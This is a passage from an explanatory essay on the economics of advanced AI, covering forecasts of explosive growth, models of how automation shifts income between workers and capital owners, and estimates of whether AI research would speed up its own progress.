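Moll and Imas also think AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy economic value. An attack that cut output by 5 percent would cancel about a third of a year's growth in the extreme scenario. But repairs would then raise growth, so attacks would hold growth down for long only if they kept getting worse or made firms afraid to use AI.

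The fifth assumption is that automated research makes technology improve explosively. Earlier sections give reasons to doubt this, but double-digit growth may not require it. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from research. Moll and Imas's claim that all five assumptions must hold is therefore too strong for a few years of rapid growth, though it may be right for growth sustained over decades.

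GDP could also miss part of what AI provides. Someone who replaces a $300 consultation with a chatbot they already pay for is better off but spends less. Korinek and colleagues leave out AI's value in unpaid work at home, most of which GDP doesn't count. Measured output could therefore rise by only 4 percent in a year when living standards improved by much more.

Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI companies expect much faster growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. Software engineers have seen their work change faster than almost anyone else's. That experience is a poor guide to hospitals and building sites, but it may apply to other desk work, which employs far more people than software does.

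### A bet on 15 percent

In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll bet that US real GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent or more within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth counts only if it takes GDP per person above the highest level reached a year or more earlier, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Including three other participants, the stakes total $60,000 for fast growth and $240,000 against.

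At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so Moll's acceptance of the bet suggests only that he thinks the chance is lower than that. Growth of 12 percent would prove the essay wrong, but Moll would still win $10,000. MacAskill would narrowly win if growth matched the extreme scenario's pace in 2030.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters are closer to Moll and Imas than to the AI companies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. Governments and private firms typically forecast growth of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

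The survey also asked about a world where AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the forecast for 2050 in that case was 3.5 percent annual growth. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or want one, would be 55 percent, which means about 10 million fewer jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists some of the economists' reasons, including ageing populations, trade wars and political instability. Several also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

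The lack of a precedent is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about a technology that might replace labour, since no earlier technology has done that. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 ordinary Americans in August and found them more optimistic about growth. Their median answers on what AI will do and how widely people will use it imply growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. However, the researchers did not ask them to forecast GDP, and a quarter gave answers that imply growth of about 3 percent or less.

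Supporters of explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. UK income per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly a 15-fold acceleration. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, considers this comparison misleading. Before the Industrial Revolution, growth varied so much from year to year that a year at ten times the average was fairly common, whereas such a year is much rarer today. An acceleration equally large relative to normal yearly variation would now raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8 percent.

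Clancy's calculation weakens the historical argument for explosive growth by showing that the 15-fold figure depends heavily on a tiny starting number. It doesn't set an upper limit on future growth, because how much growth varied in the past has no obvious connection with how much machines could produce without workers.

### The data so far

The economic statistics show little beyond rapid adoption of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, finds that AI use is growing fast among consumers and firms, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The clearest effects are on investment in data centres and on the prices of their inputs, such as memory chips.

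Carollo and colleagues think AI has so far contributed little to the recent rise in US productivity growth, because the rise mostly began before generative AI came into wide use. They find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of change among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. They did most of this analysis in June 2026 and expect most of the transition to come later.

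Nick Bloom and coauthors surveyed 6,000 company executives, and Princeton (2026) summarised the results in February. About 70 percent of the firms used AI. The executives reported that it had had little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but they expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. About three-quarters of them used AI themselves, for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

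Other surveys find much lower adoption. US Census Bureau figures for late 2025, which Korinek and colleagues use, show 18 percent of firms using AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by size. The gap probably reflects which firms answered and what they counted as use. A firm that uses AI may use it for very few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues assume that by mid-2026 people used AI for only 10 percent of the work it could affect. The work AI could affect made up 14 percent of all US work, so under this assumption AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of the total.

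At that level, a visible effect on national productivity would be surprising. Even with the extreme scenario's productivity gains, the formula gives a TFP increase of less than 0.4 percent since 2024. Official productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. The lack of a productivity boom is therefore weak evidence for moderate growth, because the data would look nearly the same at this stage in a fast scenario.

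Korinek and colleagues' equations also show when the scenarios should separate. The table gives approximate values at the start of each year.

| | Work done with AI, 2027 | Work done with AI, 2028 | Work done with AI, 2030 | Addition to TFP growth during 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.2% | 4% | 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 2.0% | 3.9% | 12% | 0.5 points |
| Extreme | 2.6% | 7.5% | 30% | 1.9 points |

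At the end of 2026 the scenarios differ by only about one percentage point in the share of work done with AI, and measurement errors could easily be that large. For example, if people were already using AI for 15 percent of the work it could affect, instead of the assumed 10 percent, the mid-2026 figure would be 2.1 percent instead of 1.4.

The labour share can't yet distinguish the scenarios either, but it could within a few years. In the substantial scenario, it falls by about four points in four years, nearly as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. Productivity may give an earlier signal. An extra 1.9 points of TFP growth in 2027 would almost triple the usual rate and be easy to detect, but an extra half point could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year.

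## The case that capital takes nearly all income

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers still receive 45 percent of income because AI does less than a third of all work. Full automation would push that share much lower. The number of people changes slowly, while the economy can keep building machines that do the same work as fast as its capacity allows. Human work then shrinks as a share of all work, and nobody can earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same job.

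### The replacement-cost ceiling

Suppose an AI system can do everything an accountant does, using computing that costs $8 an hour. No firm would pay an equally good accountant more than that. But as long as firms are paying for such systems, pay wouldn't fall to $5 either, because a rival could save money by hiring the accountant at $7 instead of using the AI. Pay would settle at about $8 an hour, or $16,000 for a year of 2,000 hours.

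The labour share can fall almost to zero without wages falling, as long as output per worker grows fast enough. If 100 workers and 100 machines each earn $8 an hour, workers get half of all income. With 10,000 machines, workers still earn $8 an hour but get only about 1 percent of income. If computing then became more valuable and its price rose to $16 an hour, wages would double and the workers' share would stay at about 1 percent.

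The ceiling rises and falls with the price of machine time. An algorithm that did the accountant's work with half the computing would lower it to $4. A higher return on capital would raise it, because the rent on a machine has to cover what its owner could earn elsewhere. Binder's estimates for robots and servers imply that replacing one worker takes about $11,000 of hardware. If that hardware had to bring in 50 percent of its price each year to cover wear and the owner's return, the ceiling would be about $5,400 a year plus electricity, and at 100 percent it would be about $10,800 plus electricity.

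### Wages rise, then fall

Wages could be well above this ceiling shortly before machines reach it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over the least demanding tasks first. They reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they can do every task people can.

In the model, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour, and σ is below one, so every task is essential. Workers earn more than machines only while each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour:

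K/L > f/(1−f)

Here K/L is capital per worker and f is the automated share of tasks. If the condition fails, too few human tasks remain to occupy everyone. Some people then return to automated tasks alongside machines, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

The table shows one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2. Output and wages both start at 1.

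| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first because workers can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines supply plenty of everything else. Once more than 83 percent of tasks are automated, the harm from workers crowding into the remaining tasks outweighs this benefit, and wages fall by 85 percent by the time automation reaches 91 percent. Going from 87 to 91 percent adds only about 6 percent to output but cuts wages by more than three-quarters, so the last steps of automation mostly move income from workers to owners.

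Weak links don't prevent this fall in wages, because the threshold K/L > f/(1−f) doesn't depend on σ. Labour stops being scarce at the same point however essential each task is. A lower σ raises wages before that point and makes the drop steeper. With σ at 0.5, wages in the same example peak at 4.7 when machines do 70 percent of tasks, then decline more gradually to 1.

Korinek and Suh also trace the factor price frontier, which is every combination of wages and returns on capital that a given level of automation allows. With σ at 0.5, the highest possible wage is A/(1−f)², where f is the share of tasks machines do and A is what a unit of capital or labour produces when either can do any task. That maximum is 100A when machines do 90 percent of tasks and 10,000A when they do 99 percent, though wages get that high only if capital is so abundant that it earns almost nothing. At 100 percent,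 the frontier shrinks to a single point, where the wage and the return on capital both equal A. More capital can always raise wages before full automation but not after it, because new machines can then produce without workers.

### The race between automation and capital

At 90 percent automation, labour stays scarce if there are more than 9 units of capital per worker. That threshold rises to 99 units at 99 percent automation and 999 at 99.9 percent. Wages therefore depend on whether capital grows as fast as automation creates new uses for it. If capital could adjust instantly, wages would keep rising until the last task was automated. If no capital were added, wages would follow the path in the table.

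When some tasks always remain, the outcome depends on what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, σ is 0.5 and capital can grow by up to 18 percent a year in the long run. Their formulas then give these long-run results:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Stays above zero |
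| 5% | 10% | 10% | Stays above zero |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | Falls to zero |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a fall to A | Falls to zero |

Wages grow faster when automation proceeds at 12 percent a year than at 5 percent, even though labour's share of income vanishes. The paper gives a labour share of one in this case, which must be a slip, since output grows faster than wages. Jones and Tonetti use an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year for US firms since 1950, far below the rate at which wages would collapse. But the model has the capital stock growing by 18 percent a year, which is a demanding assumption. If capital could grow by only 5 percent a year, wages would collapse once automation exceeded 5 percent a year.

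If machines can do every task, wages fall however much people save. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last task. When full automation takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do or that society chooses not to give them. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover around year 9, once capital accumulation has caught up with automation.

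With the starting values in these simulations, the wage under full automation is about 64 percent below the initial wage. That figure deserves little weight because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, the data don't show how productive a worker would be relative to a machine once the two are interchangeable. A model with a much higher final wage fits the same historical record. They consider the initial rise in wages robust, while the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds.

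Better technology could also raise wages again after the collapse, because the final wage equals A, the level of technology, which can grow. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, with σ equal to one in production, output and wages both grow explosively. Scarce natural resources, such as minerals, hold wages down. If these resources earn 10 percent of income and technology stands still, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even if automation continues at today's slow pace and human tasks never run out.

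A government could keep wages growing by holding automation back. In the 20-year simulation, it would have to start after about year 14. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce a small fraction of what it could have.

### Paid for the computing they save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI already exists and asks what happens to the economy as computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, and probably includes producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include hospitality, the arts, design and perhaps academic economics.

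All bottleneck work eventually goes to machines, at least in part. If people alone did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until using computers for it paid off. When all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = p (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing it would take to replicate everyone's work, and p is the value of a unit of computing. People and computers now add to output separately, so more computers no longer make people more productive. A worker earns p times the computing needed to replace them in the most demanding task they do. A person's work still has value, because it frees scarce computing for other uses.

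Supplementary work may stay entirely human because enough people are willing to do it for less than the cost of the computing that could replace them. That cost still limits their pay. If hotel receptionists' pay rose above it, for example, hotels would switch to computing.

The labour share is at most H/(Q+H), where Q is the world's computing and H is the computing needed to replicate all human workers, so it falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lowest brain figure, replicating 3.5 billion workers would take about 35,000 times the computing that exists. For the labour share to fall to 5 percent, computing would have to grow roughly 665,000-fold. That would take about 11 years if it doubled every seven months, as AI computing has recently, and 39 years if it doubled every two years. The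 labour share could reach 5 percent much sooner if AI needed less computing than a brain to do a job, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

Restrepo also argues that workers' total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If a random 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses everyone as productively as it can.

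The argument holds under its assumptions, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems. It applies to total pay, so people with particular skills can still lose heavily. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone that had to bid against data centres for land and energy might not be able to afford the old way of life. The baseline is an economy with no computing, whereas today's wages already benefit from decades of machines. In the table of Korinek and Suh's example, wages stay at or above their starting level of 1, as Restrepo's result requires, but still fall by 85 percent from their peak.

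How abruptly pay changes depends on whether computing or algorithms are in short supply. If algorithms are ready but computing is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers have time to move, and total wages rise throughout the transition. If computing is plentiful, each new algorithm spreads as soon as it works. People whose skills are still needed earn large premiums for a while, but their pay drops suddenly once AI can do the last task they could turn to. The rapid growth of AI computing makes sudden drops more plausible for desk work than for physical work, which can't be automated until the robots are built.

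### When wages fall in absolute terms

Trammell and Korinek work out the long-run cases below, in which inventors concentrate on improving machines. The labour share approaches zero in every case, but wages can follow almost any path.

| How well machines replace workers | Natural resources limit output? | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, but imperfectly | No | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
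| Perfectly | No | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Well, but imperfectly | Yes | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfectly | Yes | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

One argument compares robots to immigrants. If newcomers have exactly the same skills as the existing population, wages are unchanged once firms have added enough equipment for everyone. If the newcomers' skills differ even slightly, both groups gain from trading with each other, and total pay for the existing population rises. People whose skills are closest to the newcomers' and who can't move to other work still lose.

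Natural resources change the result because land and minerals are in fixed supply, so a growing number of machines leaves less of them for people to work with. With resources at 5 percent of income, as Trammell and Korinek assume, wages still rise unless the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above 20, which would make the two nearly interchangeable in production. Resource scarcity would reduce wages at a lower elasticity only if resources earned a much larger share of income than they do today.

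Robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment people use. In a model where robots can produce goods alone but workers need tools and buildings, better robots lead investors to shift money into robots until workers' equipment earns the same return as robots do. Each worker then has less equipment. If capital receives one third of income in the workers' sector, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29 percent. To keep wages from falling, workers' own productivity must grow at least half as fast as that of robots.

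In the early years at least, wages seem more likely to fall because investment shifts from workers' tools to robots than because land runs short, since data centres and robot factories would compete with offices and workshops for the same investment. Wages could fall this way even if robots were not perfect substitutes for every worker. But the argument assumes that improvements in robots do nothing for the tools people use, and cheaper robot-built equipment would offset some of the loss.

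### Automation that pays for itself

Workers' savings and pensions now provide part of the money for these machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026), Edhan and Hellman ask when automation could continue without that money. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which works as people do but which investors can own and expand like capital.

The threshold, which they call breakaway, is

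saving from capital income + saving from AI income ≥ investment needed

The right side is the investment needed to maintain the machines and AI systems and to automate further tasks at a required pace. Edhan and Hellman don't estimate when an economy would cross the threshold, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 40, AI 20 and workers 40. Owners save 30 percent of what capital and AI earn, or 18. If automation needs investment of 20, the other 2 must still come from workers.

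Now suppose AI takes over more tasks, and capital earns 39, AI 35 and workers 24. Owners save 22.2, which is enough to fund automation even if the investment needed has risen to 22. Their saving now covers the investment, although total output has fallen from 100 to 98, because income has moved to the people who finance machines. Breakaway lasts only if each further step of automation raises owners' saving by at least as much as it raises the investment needed.

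Past the threshold, people may still do many of the tasks, and adding more AI can raise their total income. In the model, this happens if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is below 1/α, where α is capital's share of income excluding what AI earns. If α is one third, the cutoff is an elasticity of 3. Above the cutoff, more AI lowers workers' income and therefore the savings they could contribute.

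The financing condition is probably not the main obstacle to full automation. According to research that Trammell and Korinek cite, people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital, so losing wages would reduce saving less than losing the same amount of capital income. Breakaway matters more for workers' bargaining position, because once the economy no longer needs their savings, there is one less reason to keep their incomes up.

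Edhan and Hellman also show how wage statistics could mislead near full automation. A job remains as long as a person must do at least one of its essential tasks. If a typical job has ten such tasks, about 65 percent of jobs remain when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and about 10 percent remain when they can do 99 percent. Pay in the remaining jobs can keep rising while total labour income disappears. If one job in a hundred were left and it paid three times today's wage, average pay among people in work would triple while total labour income fell by 97 percent.

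## The case that workers keep a large share of income or earn more

Labour's share of income vanishes in models where machines can do all the essential work. If people keep some of that work, the same models can give the opposite result, because better machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages can also rise while labour's share falls. Even if machines could do everything, customers might still want a person to do some of it.

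### Scarce work is well paid

In the 18th century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed. Fewer than 2 percent do now, because machines took over nearly all of that work. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and labour still gets about two thirds of all income, as Benjamin Jones (2026) points out in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs $4. Much of the difference pays for work that machines haven't transformed, such as stocking shelves and repairing trucks. When σ is below one, spending shifts in this way towards whatever hasn't become cheap.

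Benjamin Jones concludes that workers should hope AI is far better than they are at anything it takes over. AI that is only slightly cheaper than people would take their jobs without lowering prices much. The task model shows how much this matters. Suppose labour earns 60 percent of income, AI takes over half of the tasks people do, and the displaced workers all move to the other half. With σ at 0.5 and the return on capital unchanged, the results are:

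| AI's cost compared with the workers it replaces | Change in wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +11% | 32% |
| 50% | +67% | 39% |
| 10% | +184% | 51% |
| 1% | +261% | 57% |
| Free | +300% | 60% |

Wages rise in every row, but even free AI only returns the labour share to its starting level of 60 percent. The share would rise above that only if the machines that already did the other tasks also got cheaper. That could well happen, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they left it out of their scenarios for 2030.

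The table also assumes that the capital stock grows roughly fourfold and that displaced workers are just as productive in their new jobs. Benjamin Jones accepts that rapid change could be painful. In England in 1830, farm labourers rioted after threshing machines took away their winter work, though there was little or no unrest where other jobs were plentiful. He also accepts that the argument fails under full automation, because no scarce human task would be left, but he thinks full automation is still far off.

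### Computing's shrinking share of income

Computing is the best modern example of the scarcity argument. Computers are now everywhere, but computing's share of US income has fallen to about 3 percent because, in Charles Jones's words, "rapid price declines dominate".

In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell offered a pessimistic interpretation of this, in which the value of a unit of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. AI may be reversing the trend by creating new uses for computers. Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better and the world has far more computing power.

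There is also no historical example of a product that machines make from start to finish. Trammell said that capital receives only about half of what buyers pay for US computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain, and workers receive the rest. If machines took over the whole chain, capital's share of the economy could rise or fall, depending on how quickly people got all the computing they wanted. Past computing data therefore support the scarcity argument where production still needs workers, but they are weak evidence about full automation.

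### A capital share that stays near 36 percent

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulation, people do an ever smaller fraction of tasks but keep about 64 percent of income. Capital gains income when machines take over new tasks and loses it when their old tasks get cheaper. The two effects eventually balance, with capital's share at

1 / (µ(1−σ))

Here µ measures how quickly machines get worse, relative to people, as automation approaches the last tasks. With σ at 0.3, a capital share of 36 percent requires µ to be about 3.9. At that value, each time the number of tasks left to people halves, machines are about 15 times worse, relative to people, at the next task to be automated. The March draft gives µ as 3.46, which would make the capital share 41 percent, but this value was probably swapped with the 3.93 listed for a neighbouring parameter.

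The result depends heavily on µ. If machines became only four times worse with each halving, capital's share would settle at 71 percent. Jones and Tonetti chose µ to match capital's share of income between 1950 and 2023, but the long-run share depends on the last few tasks, which nobody has automated yet. A stable share is therefore a real possibility, but past data can't confirm it. It also requires that some task is never automated.

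### When machines are easy to build

Workers may gain from automation even if their share of income falls, provided investors can keep adding machines without the return on capital rising. Owners then earn no more per machine, so the benefit of better technology has to go to workers.

Suppose it takes $60 of labour and $40 of machine time to make $100 of output. AI then replaces half of the labour, using $20 of extra machine time. At the old wage, the same output costs $90. Firms expand to profit from the difference, and they compete for workers until wages have risen by a third and the cost is back to $100. Labour's share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, but every worker earns more. Korinek and colleagues cite a general version of this result. Caselli and Manning proved in 2019 that if the return on capital is fixed, new technology can't lower the average wage.

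Over a few years, however, the return to capital rises, because capital takes time to build. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, wages would be 5.5 percent higher by 2030 if the return stayed the same. In their main version, the return rises by 4.6 percent, which reduces the wage gain to 1.9 percent, before counting the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs.

Wages can even fall if AI cuts costs only a little and the capital stock grows too slowly. Wages rise in the substantial scenario, according to Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula, as long as the capital stock grows by at least 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns. They assume it grows by 3 percent. But if AI cut the cost of each task by only about 10 percent, the capital stock would have to grow by 8.6 percent for wages to rise.

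If AI then takes over the rest of the labour for another $20 of machine time, output costs $80 at the old rents, all of it for machines. With no wages left to bid up, firms compete for machines instead, and rents rise by a quarter. Machines that could replace all the original workers now cost $50, so those workers can earn at most $50, compared with $60 at the start and $80 when AI did half the work.

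The argument fails here because, after full automation, a boom in building machines no longer raises wages or brings the return on capital back down. It has those effects before full automation because extra machines still need workers.

Fast growth could undermine the argument even before full automation. Under the Ramsey rule with η at 1.5, a rise in consumption growth from 2 to 20 percent a year would raise the return that savers require by 27 percentage points. Savers would then no longer fund machines at the old return, even if some work still needed people.

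### Higher wages from a smaller share

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) work out how far labour's share can fall before wages do. They hold capital per worker fixed and compare different degrees of automation, each with its own labour share and output. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. While labour's share is above that level, further automation raises output by a larger percentage than it reduces the share, so wages rise, but once the share is below it, further automation lowers wages.

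The simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, gives the wage as

w = λ A k^(1−λ)

where λ is the labour share, k is capital per hour worked and A is the level of technology. The wage is highest when λ equals 1/ln k, provided that is below one. The best share is therefore lower in economies with more capital per worker, where automation has more machinery to put to use.

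Autor and Kausik apply a more general version to US data for 1954–2019 and to data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to about 2021. They estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve countries. In the US, reducing it by 1 percent (from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, for example) would raise wages by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth over the period to the falling labour share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

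These estimates are much less convincing than the theorem because they depend on the units used to measure capital. In the simple formula, with $200 of capital per hour worked, cutting the labour share from 60 to 50 percent raises wages by 42 percent. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, wages fall by 29 percent. This happens because the formula holds A fixed as automation changes, which assumes that automation does not affect output when k equals one. Autor and Kausik measure capital in dollars and euros, so they assume automation has no effect at one dollar or euro of capital per hour worked, and nothing in the data justifies choosing that amount.

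The theorem also assumes that labour's share falls because of better technology or more capital. If it falls because firms gain market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. The theorem does not rule out a fall in wages under full automation. If capital per worker is fixed, the wage goes to zero as the labour share does, so workers need either a share that stops falling or enough new capital to make up for the loss.

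### Work that customers want from people

When customers are paying for a person's involvement, a cheaper machine isn't a substitute, so the cost of machine time no longer limits pay. This argument can therefore hold even under full automation. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects spending to shift towards what he calls the relational sector, where a human's presence is part of the value. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, which together employ nearly 50 million people in the US.

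His main reason is that people buy different things as they get richer. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the historical shift between agriculture, manufacturing and services, while price changes explain about a quarter. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for spending such as eating out, entertainment and education.

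Imas also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind, rather than one of many copies, raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent but AI-made prints by only 21 percent. This suggests that buyers see AI art as easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show how much more patients would pay for a human nurse. Imas says nobody has the data to tell which jobs customers want people to do.

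Even strong demand for human services might leave workers with a small share of income. In a fully automated economy, the labour share would be roughly

share of output consumed × share of consumption spent on human services × share of the price that pays the person

If people consumed half of output, spent 40 percent of that on human services, and half of the price of each service went to the person providing it, labour would receive 10 percent of income. Wages could still be higher than today if output grew enough. But the more an economy reinvests in machines, the smaller the share of output people consume, which reduces labour's share. Imas claims only that labour's share won't shrink to zero.

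Trammell's main objection to the prediction of a large labour share is that inventors will keep creating new things for machines to make. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past who predicts that, once horses, yogurt and yurts are plentiful, people will spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people got cars, medicines and computers, and they still spend a negligible share of their money on singers. What rich people buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are as rich, because there will be new products by then. The objection is strong, though nurses and teachers may be harder to replace with new products than singers were.

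### New tasks

New kinds of work have replaced old ones before. According to Imas, six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks for people offset the income lost to automation. In the model's "substantial" scenario, machines take over 9 percent of the work people did, and one new task appears for every four automated, so the net loss is about 7 percent. If a new task appeared for every automated one, the net loss would be zero.

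New tasks don't necessarily make the economy more productive, however. Jones and Tonetti point out that when every task is essential, an additional one, such as repairing computers, can reduce output because it adds another weak link. They prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough and then a GPS-guided tractor. Labour's share holds up in their baseline simulation without any new tasks.

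Under full automation, machines could do the new tasks too, so a new task would add to labour's share only if customers wanted a person to do it.

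## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI improves it

The fastest growth forecasts rely on AI labs speeding up their own progress once machines do all the research. Each advance in software gives a lab more or better AI researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next advance takes more work. The first effect is stronger when the returns to research, r, are above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software fall between 0.8 and 2, so economists can't yet say whether progress at a fully automated lab would speed up or slow down.

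### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose a fully automated lab has a fixed amount of computing, K, and its software gets S units of research out of each unit of computing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts the product of the two into the ideas production function in place of human effort:

dS/dt = (KS)^λ S^(1−β)

The growth rate is then K^λ S^(λ−β), which rises as software improves only if r is greater than 1. A one-off delivery of new chips would speed up research at once, but it wouldn't change whether progress then accelerates or slows.

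If research divides perfectly into parallel work (λ = 1), each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve software 32-fold | Time to improve it a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 91 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 20 months |
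| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.8 months | 3.4 months |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. At r = 0.7, progress slows with every doubling, but software still gets about 30 times better in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the pace of AI progress in early 2025, when more and better chips also contributed. An r somewhat below 1 therefore still allows a brief period of rapid progress.

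Acceleration is more gradual if researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.2, all the doublings together would take about 18 times as long as the first, instead of 9 times.

### Estimates of r

When technology grows at a steady rate,

r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

If AI software were like technology in general, for which Davidson and colleagues use an r of 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. Estimates of r for chips are much higher. Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's Law imply an r of about 5, and Eth and Davidson report 7 for computing hardware over its history and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. They say their figures may be somewhat too high, but even half of either would be well above 1, whereas it is uncertain whether r for software exceeds 1.

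*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers five kinds of software. The best data were for the chess engine Stockfish, where the estimate of r was just below 1. The value was probably above 1 for image recognition and almost certainly above 1 for programs that solve logic problems (range 1.3 to 6.9).

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured the effort behind language models both by counting published papers and by tracking OpenAI's staff and computing since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing 3.7-fold, while training efficiency tripled each year. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, these figures put r at about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from counting papers.

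Cunningham and colleagues also use growth at AI labs. They assume that software efficiency, staff and computing for experiments all triple each year, which puts r at 1. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which relies mainly on how fast the computing needed to run a model at a fixed standard has fallen.

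Eth and Davidson make a broader judgement, putting the figure between 1 and 4. They start from estimates like those for image recognition and add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms of all kinds, which improved by 28 percent a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7 percent. They then allow for gains that these studies miss, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model. They roughly halve the range for a lab with fixed hardware, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments.

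| What improved | Source | Measure of effort or method | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | Fitted to Stockfish data | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024 | Number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – |
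| AI software, growing hardware | Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Judgement from several fields | – | 1–4 |
| AI software, fixed hardware | Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Judgement from several fields | – | 0.5–2 |
| AI software | Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Lab staff and computing | 1 | – |
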